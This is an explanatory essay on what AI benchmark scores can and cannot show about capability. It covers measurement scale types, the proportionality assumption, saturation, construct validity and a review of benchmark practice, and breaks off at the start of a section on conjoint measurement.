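# Proportionality Assumptions in AI Benchmarks: What a Score Says About Capability or Risk

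## Scores, capabilities and the assumption that links them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming and mathematics problems, with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to compare AI systems. Developers publish scores when they release a new model, and commentators plot them over time to judge how fast the technology is improving.

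People conclude from such plots that progress is slowing, that the latest model was a big jump, or that AI is halfway to the level of a human expert. These claims depend on how much models differ, which a ranking doesn't show. "Slowing" compares one gain with an earlier one, and "halfway" compares the distance covered with the distance left. Claims about rates are now common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its general capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss a measure of OpenAI's models that has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

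Readers usually want a benchmark score to tell them about something else, such as coding ability or the risk of a cyberattack, which is called the target property. The score and the target property are easy to confuse. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that benchmark tasks are similar but not identical to the tasks people care about. A high score therefore means little unless it gives a good estimate of performance on the real tasks, and the paper argues that it rarely does.

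### Three possible links

Here *s* is a system's score and *t* is the amount of the target property the system has. The strength of the link between *s* and *t* determines which claims the scores can support.

| Link | Type of scale | Claims it permits | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = *f*(*s*), with *f* always increasing | Ordinal | "A is better than B"; "this is the best model yet" | Hardness of minerals |
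| *t* = *a* + *ks*, with *k* above zero | Interval | The above, and "this gain was twice that one"; "progress is slowing" | Temperature in Celsius |
| *t* = *ks*, with *k* above zero | Ratio | All of the above, and "A is twice as capable as B"; "capability doubles every year" | Length |

The terms "ratio", "interval" and "ordinal" scale come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without harming their use. A ratio scale allows only multiplication by a constant, as from inches to feet. An interval scale also allows a shift of the zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any transformation that keeps the ranking, even if it changes the relative sizes of the gaps.

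Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a test for individual claims. A numerical claim is meaningful only if its truth stays the same under every permitted rescaling. If today's high is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius the same highs are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15, so "10% hotter" depends on the scale. Ratios of differences pass the test. Highs of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit rise by 19 and then 20, and the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

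The same test applies to claims about AI. "We are halfway there" requires a ratio scale if progress is counted from no ability at all. If it is counted from an earlier model, an interval scale is enough, but the speaker must also know which score corresponds to the goal, and that score is seldom 100% on a benchmark. Rankings alone can support a claim about how many months one company trails another. If one company's model reaches in June a score that a rival's model reached the previous October, the eight-month lag survives any order-preserving rescaling, because equal scores stay equal.

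Statisticians have disputed how much authority Stevens's types should have. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people who applied the scheme ignored both its early critics and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself accepted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. The argument about benchmarks requires only his warning that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

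### The proportionality assumption

Lizka Vaintrob (2026) writes in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that before anyone compares the sizes of gains or infers a slowdown from a chart, the numbers "need to be proportional to whatever we're actually trying to measure". Strictly, a score *s* is proportional to a target property *t* when *t* = *ks*. Claims about speeding up or slowing down need only *t* = *a* + *ks*, because the constant *a* drops out when one value of *t* is subtracted from another. People use "proportional" loosely for both, so the proportionality assumption is the premise that differences or ratios between scores match differences or ratios in the target property.

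Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. At the time, its main tiers held 300 problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, though nobody would say it is halfway to automating mathematics. If the best score rises by 20 percentage points, 60 more problems have been solved. A new training method may have made the model better at mathematics, or the model may have learned one technique that applies to 60 similar problems. Telling which requires looking at the newly solved problems, and Vaintrob argues that the benchmark is then working as a set of test cases and no longer as a ruler.

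According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 295 problems in the main tiers and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not directly comparable.

An older example shows how a percentage can mislead about the level of an ability. When OpenAI's o3 model scored 25% on FrontierMath, at least one observer expected it to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, compared that forecast with the performance of a smaller related model, o3-mini. With the help of a programming tool, o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, but as far as the post's author knew, it could not solve a single recent olympiad problem. This evidence is indirect, because the public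 could not yet try o3 itself, but it shows that a similar score on very hard problems did not mean o3-mini could solve nearly all of the easier olympiad ones.

Vaintrob trusts some axes more than others. She is more relaxed about measures that estimate a real quantity: METR's time horizons (which use human working time as their unit), studies of how much faster people work with AI help, the profits an AI agent earns, or the amount of text a model can take in at once. She also accepts scores that belong to an activity by definition, such as Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses. She might also accept unusually careful collections of tasks, and her tentative example is GDPval, an attempt at a representative sample of knowledge work. She says she has no real background in benchmarking and did not vet the post carefully. This does not weaken her central argument, which follows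 from Stevens, but her list of exceptions is more a matter of judgement. The list also does not cover the case where a score has good units but does not rise in proportion to the capability people want to know about.

### From the measurement to what people care about

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, splits the link between a score and a capability into two steps, one from the measurement to the thing measured and the other from the thing measured to what we care about. If a runner takes 20 seconds over 100 metres, both steps are nearly exact, and it is fair to call that runner about half as fast as a professional sprinter. A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed just as accurately, but footballing ability is not proportional to running speed, so the second step fails. For a school mathematics test, both steps are unreliable. A pupil with six marks out of ten is probably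 better at mathematics than a pupil with four, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. Psychologists discuss the second step as construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the target property.

Weak links can preserve rankings without preserving the size of differences. Let *s* be the score, *m* the thing measured and *t* the target property, with *m* = *g*(*s*) and *t* = *h*(*m*). If *g* and *h* both increase, *t* increases with *s*, so the ranking is preserved. One extra point of score represents a change in *t* equal to the slope of *g* multiplied by the slope of *h*. Equal steps in score therefore mean equal steps in *t* only if that product is constant along the whole scale. In practice, this requires both links to be straight lines, since there is no reason to expect two curves to cancel exactly.

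Real links are noisy as well as curved, so a higher score only makes it more likely that a system is better. If the correlation is 0.7 at each step, the errors in the two steps are unrelated, and everything follows a bell curve, then the correlation between score and target property is 0.49. For a randomly chosen pair of systems, the higher scorer is then better about 66% of the time, which supports little more than "probably better". Lewis writes that the ordinal claim survives so long as the correlations are above zero. That seems slightly too generous, because if the errors are related, both steps can have positive correlations while the score and the target property have none. A developer who trains a model on test-like questions at the expense of everything else could produce such a case.

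A dispute from the past few weeks involves both steps. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and the sevenfold claim above uses this measure. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

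Perplexity has an exact mathematical definition, but David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces per word, which lowers perplexity per piece. The link between perplexity and capability looks even weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in OpenAI's own data, although almost three years separate them and the later model is far more capable. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

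When two models have nearly the same score but very different abilities, even *t* = *f*(*s*) fails. This matters for Pachocki's proposal, but less than it might, because a limit of the form "do not go below this value" needs only a trustworthy order, which the additional measurements could help to supply. "Seven times faster" is true of perplexity, but applying it to capability requires an interval scale.

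### Three curves from the same scores

Suppose the best model's score on a benchmark is 20% one year, 40% the next, and 60% the year after. One can also express each score as odds, the number of successes per failure, or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 20 points |
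| Odds | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Log-odds | −1.39 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Progress is steady in the first row. It accelerates in the second, where the second year's gain is twice the first year's, and slows down in the third. Every row describes the same answers to the same questions and ranks the three models in the same order.

Each of the three scales has a legitimate use. The plain score suits someone who cares only about these tasks and counts them equally. Odds suit someone who wants to know how many successes to expect before a failure. Log-odds are standard in statistical models of ability. In these models, the size of the steps depends on a link function, the curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. The test results cannot determine which scale matches the target property. Anyone who reads "steady progress" off the chart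 has chosen the plain score in the first row, usually because the scores were reported that way.

### Floors, ceilings and saturation

Percentages also cannot exceed 100%. If the log-odds in the example now rise by a constant 0.81 each year, the score goes from 60% to 77%, then to 88%, 94% and 97%. The yearly gains shrink from 17 points to 3, and a chart of the scores appears to show progress stalling, although the log-odds are still rising at the same rate. This is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect is its counterpart at the bottom of the scale, where weak systems all score close to the minimum and the scores no longer show the differences between them.

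Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, have risen from near chance to near the practical maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. Random guessing yields 25%, so a score of 50% does not show twice the knowledge of a score of 25%, which may reflect no knowledge at all. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical maximum near 93%. Scores rose 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and only 3.8 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, but GPT-4 had left only about 7 points to gain.

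Such a benchmark is close to saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed. If the top models cluster well below a plausible ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant, and it may recover when a new kind of model arrives. The paper measures saturation by dividing the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the uncertainty in that gap. By this method, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often.

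Akhtar and colleagues' finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is more reliable than the exact share they count as saturated. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes close scores much harder to tell apart. When they used the full number of questions instead, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category.

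Developers have responded by moving to other benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the reports for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, but notes that a company may also omit a benchmark because of cost or marketing. A long-run chart of progress therefore has to switch from one benchmark to the next, each with its own floor, ceiling and spacing.

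### When even the order fails

So far the ranking has mostly stayed the same, but it may change when a benchmark mixes skills, because the total then depends on how much each skill counts. Vaintrob gives a rough example from FrontierMath in late 2025, in which one model solves about 40% of the main tiers and 20% of Tier 4, and another solves 60% and 5%. The second model is well ahead if every problem counts equally, but the first is ahead if Tier 4 carries more than about 57% of the weight, a defensible choice for someone interested in research-level mathematics.

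The leading models of September 2026 also ranked differently depending on the subjects tested. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the version of the index that covers only software engineering, Fable led 167 to 164. Which model is more capable therefore depends on what the capability is for.

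Difficulty can distort scores in the same way within a single skill. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a set of weights along a line from easy to hard. Two models that do equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones will look almost tied if most questions are easy. If each model is stronger at different levels of difficulty, their ranking can flip when the mix of questions changes. Sun, Yu and colleagues prove that the ranking cannot flip when the gap between the models, on the mix of difficulties one cares about, is large enough relative to the mismatch between that mix and the benchmark's. They also prove that an improvement confined to a range of difficulty with no questions can go undetected, however often one repeats the test.

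Sun and colleagues then estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks. In 10 of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. That figure also relies on an interval scale, since they derive difficulty from a log-odds model and treat equal steps on its scale as equal differences in difficulty. A flip is possible even without that assumption.

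No formula for combining results removes the problem in general. Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, shows that no method of merging several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible pattern of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the theorem to benchmarks that combine several tasks and criteria, and looks for regularities in the results that would make a sound overall ranking possible. A model that scores higher than another on every component stays ahead under any positive weights, so no such analysis is needed in that case.

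## Conceptual work and reviews: what must be shown before a score supports a claim

A score's scale type determines which claims it could support if it measured the target property. Construct validity concerns whether it does measure that property. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or perseverance, so testers infer it from what people do.

AI researchers originally adopted benchmarks to rein in exaggerated claims. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers kept failing to deliver on promises like this, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of the work, could not easily tell whether the field was progressing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how the agency turned in the late 1980s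 to narrow, well-defined problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for testing them.

Researchers later began to make large claims based on the benchmarks themselves. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022, first presented in 2021) compared this to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold particular things, such as carrots or things you find on a wall, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", opens onto the street. Benchmarks such as ImageNet (labelled photographs) and GLUE (language exercises) are just as finite and specific, but researchers took high scores on them as evidence of progress towards general visual or language understanding. Raji and colleagues objected to the word "general", though they did not deny that the benchmarks were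 useful.

### Rival accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares their main accounts and applies them to language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the oldest account of construct validity discussed here in 1955. In their view, a construct such as mathematical ability gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawlike relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Before writing any questions, the developers of a mathematics benchmark would have to write down which narrower tasks make up mathematical ability and which other abilities should rise with it. Then they would check these predictions. Scores should correlate strongly with those from an independently built benchmark for the same task.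 They should also correlate with related abilities, such as working memory, and much less with unrelated ones, such as emotional intelligence. If people use the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, it should predict how well models do that.

Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 for a stricter and simpler rule. A test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. For a mathematics benchmark, someone would have to show that a model has mathematical ability and that this ability, rather than something else, produces its right answers. Borsboom wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". For example, if better-resourced developers train on more of the internet, their models may both know more mathematics and remember more of the test questions. The scores would then correlate with ability even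 if memory produced many of the answers.

Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for now. Researchers who study how language models work internally have found mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. On their view, a developer states the claim, lists the assumptions that connect the score to it, and gives evidence for each one. The same score can be valid evidence that a model solves school problems but poor evidence that it can check an engineer's calculations. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of validity. Freiesleben objects that this makes validity very broad and offers little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical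 constructs usually need a network to support them, so the accounts can be used together.

The accounts differ in how much they help with the proportionality assumption. A network built on correlations helps little, because a curved relationship can barely lower a correlation. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target property equals the square of the score. The two correlate at 0.97, which most researchers would accept as excellent agreement. But a rise in score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the target property, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, almost six times as much. Borsboom's rule has a similar gap, since an effect need not be proportional to its cause. Kane's approach deals with the problem most directly, because anyone who claims that one gain was twice another must provide further evidence for that claim.

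### One score and a ladder of claims

Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane and summarise the approach as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement together with assumptions implies an inference. The more ambitious the inference, the more assumptions it needs. The table applies their conditions to a model's score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. Every row except the first is one of their conditions; they take the first for granted.

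| Claim | Condition to add |
|---|---|
| The model solved 62.5% of these problems | The answer key is right and the test set-up is known |
| It would solve about 62.5% of similar problems | The problems are independent of the model, come at random from one population, and are numerous enough |
| It would do about as well on other mathematics benchmarks | Performance holds up across kinds of problem, and different scoring rules tell a consistent story |
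| Its mathematical ability is at this level | The problems capture what matters in mathematics and cover its range, and the scoring rule reflects success |
| It reasons well in general | A plausible theory states what reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities, and the test samples the behaviour the theory picks out |

Having enough problems is the easiest condition to meet. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points with 12,500 random problems and 5.5 with 300. Independence is harder, because the training data may include the problems or similar ones. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems written by other researchers, which suggests that some of the original score came from prior exposure.

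Success on similar problems may not show mathematical ability, even when nobody has seen the test beforehand. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, an American school contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on these questions would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers, which such models have struggled with.

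*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators begin with the exact claim and ask what evidence it needs. Stanford HAI's policy brief on that work, *Validating Claims About AI*, uses the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Expert mathematical reasoning also requires common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which olympiad questions hardly test. A model might have all of these abilities, but the evidence for them would have to come from somewhere else. A claim about general reasoning goes even further beyond what an olympiad score can show.

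### What the ladder shows about ImageNet

Freiesleben and Zezulka applied their conditions to ImageNet, where models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Between 2010 and 2015 the best error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and the field took this as progress in image classification generally. Several teams have built alternative tests, which provide unusually good evidence on whether that conclusion was right.

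In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the same procedure used for ImageNet. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept the same ranking. A comparison of 16 models on other image collections also found nearly the same ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model classifies images better, but that its error rates do not carry over to other tests.

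The same studies contain some evidence about the gaps between models, which matter more for proportionality than the models' order. In the 2019 study, the more accurate models lost less accuracy on the new photographs, so the gaps between good and weak models widened. In another study, the relative gains from one model to the next shrank when experts gave each photograph all the labels that fitted it. But six well-known improvements in method brought similar gains on ImageNet and on ImageNot, a data set built to differ from it. The size of a gain therefore carried over only sometimes, while the order of the models was far more stable.

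The scoring rule was part of the problem. An answer counted as correct if the official label was among a model's five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earned full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. About a fifth of the photographs had more than one plausible label, so a model could also be marked wrong when its guesses were sensible.

Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models for predicting the life outcomes of 15-year-olds from survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Some people concluded that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this conclusion would require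 a wide enough range of models, enough data, and measurements of everything relevant. The survey had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, and later interviews revealed influences it had missed, such as one child's strong support network outside the home. By the same reasoning, the failure of every current model on a benchmark does not show that no AI could do the task.

### The theory of error behind an average

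Most evaluators report the share of correct answers and call it a capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that this silently adopts classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century. Its basic equation is

φ = θ + ε,

where φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε random error. The theory has two premises. The error averages out to zero, and it is unrelated to the true score. If both hold, a long enough test will reveal the true score, and the gaps between models' averages will match the gaps between their true scores.

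The first premise is reasonable for people. Someone who misreads one question will probably read the next one correctly. Language models make more systematic errors, because their answers shift with the wording of a question, with settings such as the amount of randomness in the output, and with the instructions that come before it. Jo and Wilson add a term for each to the score on question *i*:

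φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(wording) + *r*(settings) + *g*(context) + … + εᵢ.

The extra terms could still cancel out if a benchmark sampled many wordings at random, but benchmarks usually contain only one wording of each question, and the same few people often wrote all the questions.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight simple tasks, such as choosing the word that rhymes with another, and compared each model's accuracy on the original wording of the questions with its average over 20 rewordings. The two figures differed by up to 15 percentage points, and which was higher depended on both the model and the task. On questions about cause and effect, the smaller of two models from Google's Gemma family beat the larger one on the original wording but lost to it on the rewordings. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from 2025, and its smaller version showed differences mostly below 8 points on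 a film-recommendation task and somewhat larger ones on graduate-level science questions.

This is good evidence that wording effects need not average out to zero. It is weaker evidence of their size today, because the leading models are now far more capable than any of these nine.

Two findings also count against the second premise, because in both the error depends on ability. Bean and colleagues note that complicated instructions can lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores, even when the benchmark isn't meant to test instruction following. Weaker models also lost more accuracy than stronger ones on the new ImageNet photographs.

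How much damage an error does depends on its pattern. Suppose three successive models have true scores of 40, 50 and 60.

| Case | First model | Second model | Third model | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 40 | 50 | 60 | |
| Every model loses 10 points | 30 | 40 | 50 | Differences, but not ratios |
| Weaker models lose more (15, 5 and 0) | 25 | 45 | 60 | Order only |
| Errors differ by model (+8, −5 and 0) | 48 | 45 | 60 | Not even order |

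In the third row, steady progress looks like a slowdown because the score rises by 20 points and then by 15. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the scores more precise but would not correct this error.

A defender of classical test theory could make both premises true by defining the true score as the average a model would get if it took the same test, in the same set-up, endlessly many times. The error then necessarily averages out to zero and is unrelated to the true score. But that true score belongs to one set of wordings and one set-up, and anyone who wants to call it mathematical ability still has to justify the remaining steps from the score to that ability.

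### Disagreement over the remedy

Most of these critics agree on the problem. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* describes it as a missing step: machine-learning researchers "appear to jump straight from background concepts to measurement instruments", without first defining those concepts precisely. The critics disagree about what the missing step should be.

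Freiesleben wants a nomological network and would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. Developers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine them into a weighted score for reasoning, and check whether that score relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. He prefers a theory of human minds because people who read that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense.

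Abilities may fit together differently in language models than in people. Some studies suggest that models can do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which would be unexpected under the human theory. Either the tests are poor or the theory does not fit models, and there is no general rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but it could lead researchers to dismiss evidence that the theory is wrong about AI. In their joint paper, he and Zezulka are more cautious about comparing models with people, writing that it remains unclear how "cognition" in language models works or whether it resembles ours.

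Jo and Wilson want evaluators to choose a theory of capability and state it, though they do not think any one theory is best. They show why the choice matters by analysing the same models' answers under four theories. Plain averages and item response theory, which takes the difficulty of each question into account, mostly ranked the models alike but differed on how far apart they were. One model from Alibaba's Qwen family had a modest lead on a word-category task by average score, and a much larger lead when its success on hard questions counted for more.

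Estimates of individual skills also changed with the analysis. Several models did badly at recommending films, and an analysis that treated this as a test of social reasoning gave them low scores for that skill. Their social reasoning scores rose markedly in a second analysis, which allowed for the possibility that the models didn't know enough about the world. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators state on a short card what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, which sources of variation they have allowed for, and whether the result holds under other theories. Evaluators could start doing this immediately and with little effort, but disclosing assumptions doesn't make them true.

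*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues for a more thorough change. It treats a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. Engineers measure fragility by varying the force and finding the point at which the glass breaks, rather than by hitting it with a random assortment of objects and counting how often it breaks. On this view, a benchmark average is like testing a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, such as a piece of chocolate and a person's hand, finding that five react, and reporting the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would set off more indicators, so the number is related to temperature, but it has no unit and depends on which indicators happened to be available.

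Their alternative is to estimate *p*(*v* | π, θ), the probability of success *v* given the task's demands π and the system's properties θ. For arithmetic, the demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. An evaluator would specify these demands before testing, vary them systematically, and report the resulting curve or a summary of it, such as the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds.

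Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one error spoils the answer. It solves about 90% of ten-step problems, and its success rate falls to 50% at about 69 steps. A model that gets 99.5% of steps right solves about 95% of ten-step problems and reaches 50% at about 138 steps. The improvement adds about 5 points to the score on a ten-step benchmark, but it doubles the length of problem the model can solve half the time.

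Both descriptions are correct, and the second has a real unit, but the better model is not necessarily twice as useful. Someone whose problems all have ten steps gains only the 5 points. Voudouris and colleagues also admit that nobody yet knows which features make problems hard for language models. One can guess for arithmetic, but it is much less clear what to count for legal advice or original research. Voudouris and colleagues hope that curves from safe tests will allow predictions about tasks too dangerous to test. This works only if the curve keeps its shape outside the tested range, which the safe tests cannot check.

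This proposal is the most useful for claims about how much models differ, because the unit comes from the tasks and not from the scores. A network is better suited to asking whether a benchmark measures reasoning at all.

Some researchers doubt that benchmarks need so much theory. Jo and Wilson acknowledge the view that a benchmark is an engineering tool meant to be quick, standard and roughly right. The history of machine learning partly supports this view. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that statisticians would have locked the test data away, while machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years. According to standard statistical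 theory, this should have ruined the results, yet the field advanced. The ImageNet studies suggest one reason. The rankings held up, and an engineer choosing between two methods needs to know only which is better. The success of benchmarks in engineering is therefore weak evidence that the size of a gain is meaningful.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark developers follow validity theory. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 or 2020 up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. Human reviewers cut these to 445. In a check on 50 papers, the automatic screening kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review.

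Twenty-nine experts then answered a list of questions about each paper. For 46 papers, two reviewers answered independently so that Bean and colleagues could see how often reviewers agreed.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | 54% |
| Chooses at least some test items at random | 17.1% | 38% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not reported |
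| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% | 54% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% | 80% |

The 16% figure is striking because without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader can't tell a real difference between two models from luck. In 12.3% of cases the developers used only data that were easy to get, and another 27.0% relied partly on such data (elsewhere the paper gives 27.0% as the total). Fewer than one benchmark in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks. Even where papers defined what they measured, about half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness.

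Papers rarely offered the evidence that would matter most for the strongest claims. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 23 papers, about 5%, actually compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review reports 31.2%, but this includes 119 cases in which the reviewers had simply judged the benchmark itself to be realistic.

Some of these percentages are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its subject. If each had answered "yes" for a random 78% of papers, they would have agreed about 66% of the time. The sample was small, at 46 papers, and average agreement across all 30 questions was higher, at 68%. Still, the share of benchmarks with a definition could be well above or below 78%, and the answers about sampling are no more reliable. The broad finding that most papers leave out some important part of the argument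 is safer, because it does not depend on any single question.

A review of papers also shows only what developers wrote about their benchmarks, so it does not measure how well the benchmarks work. A paper may leave out evidence that its developers had or that others gathered later. For example, the studies that showed how well ImageNet's rankings carry over appeared years after its developers had published their paper. A paper may also argue at length for a benchmark that later turns out to be full of errors. Checking whether a benchmark is valid requires testing models on it and on something else. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own, so it provides little evidence about many of the tests that developers now quote when they launch a model.

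Reviewers judged that a paper's claims stayed within its own definition of what it measured in 435 cases and went beyond it in 18, and two reviewers agreed on this question 93% of the time. This result goes against the usual complaint that benchmark developers overclaim. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but they doubt that its scores measure logical reasoning, as some people take them to. If that is typical, much of the overclaiming happens after publication, when other people quote the score. The review did not cover those later uses. It also included no question about whether equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability, so its results do not show how many developers had considered the proportionality assumption.

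## Mathematical results: when a scale of ability has real units

Stevens sorted scales into types but gave no reliable way to tell which type a particular set of numbers belongs to. A school can call its total marks an interval scale, and no one can disprove that from the marks alone. Mathematicians and psychologists have since worked out what evidence would show which type a scale is.

### How a quantity earns its numbers

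Anyone can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or place them end to end to make a longer one, without using numbers. The question in representational measurement is whether numbers can represent comparisons and combinations like these.

Length is a ratio scale because rods obey certain rules, or axioms, and not because anyone decided it was one. For example, swapping one rod in a chain for a longer rod makes the chain longer, and enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, will extend past any long one. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) describes two results that follow from these axioms. Every rod can be given a number so that longer rods get larger numbers and joined rods get the sum. Any two ways of doing this differ only by a constant factor, as inches and centimetres do, which makes the scale a ratio scale.

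Mental abilities can't be joined end to end, as rods can when measuring length. In 1940, most members of a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that this made fundamental measurement in psychology impossible. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce with the statistician John Tukey in 1964, proved that trade-offs between two factors can serve as a basis for measurement instead.

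### Conjoint measurement and double cancellation

Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors together produce a result that one can put in order. On a benchmark, the factors are a model's ability and a question's easiness, and the result is the success rate *P*. The theory asks whether some increasing function *M* turns the success rate into a sum:

*M*(*P*) = ability + easiness.

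Here are made-up success rates for three models on three kinds of question.

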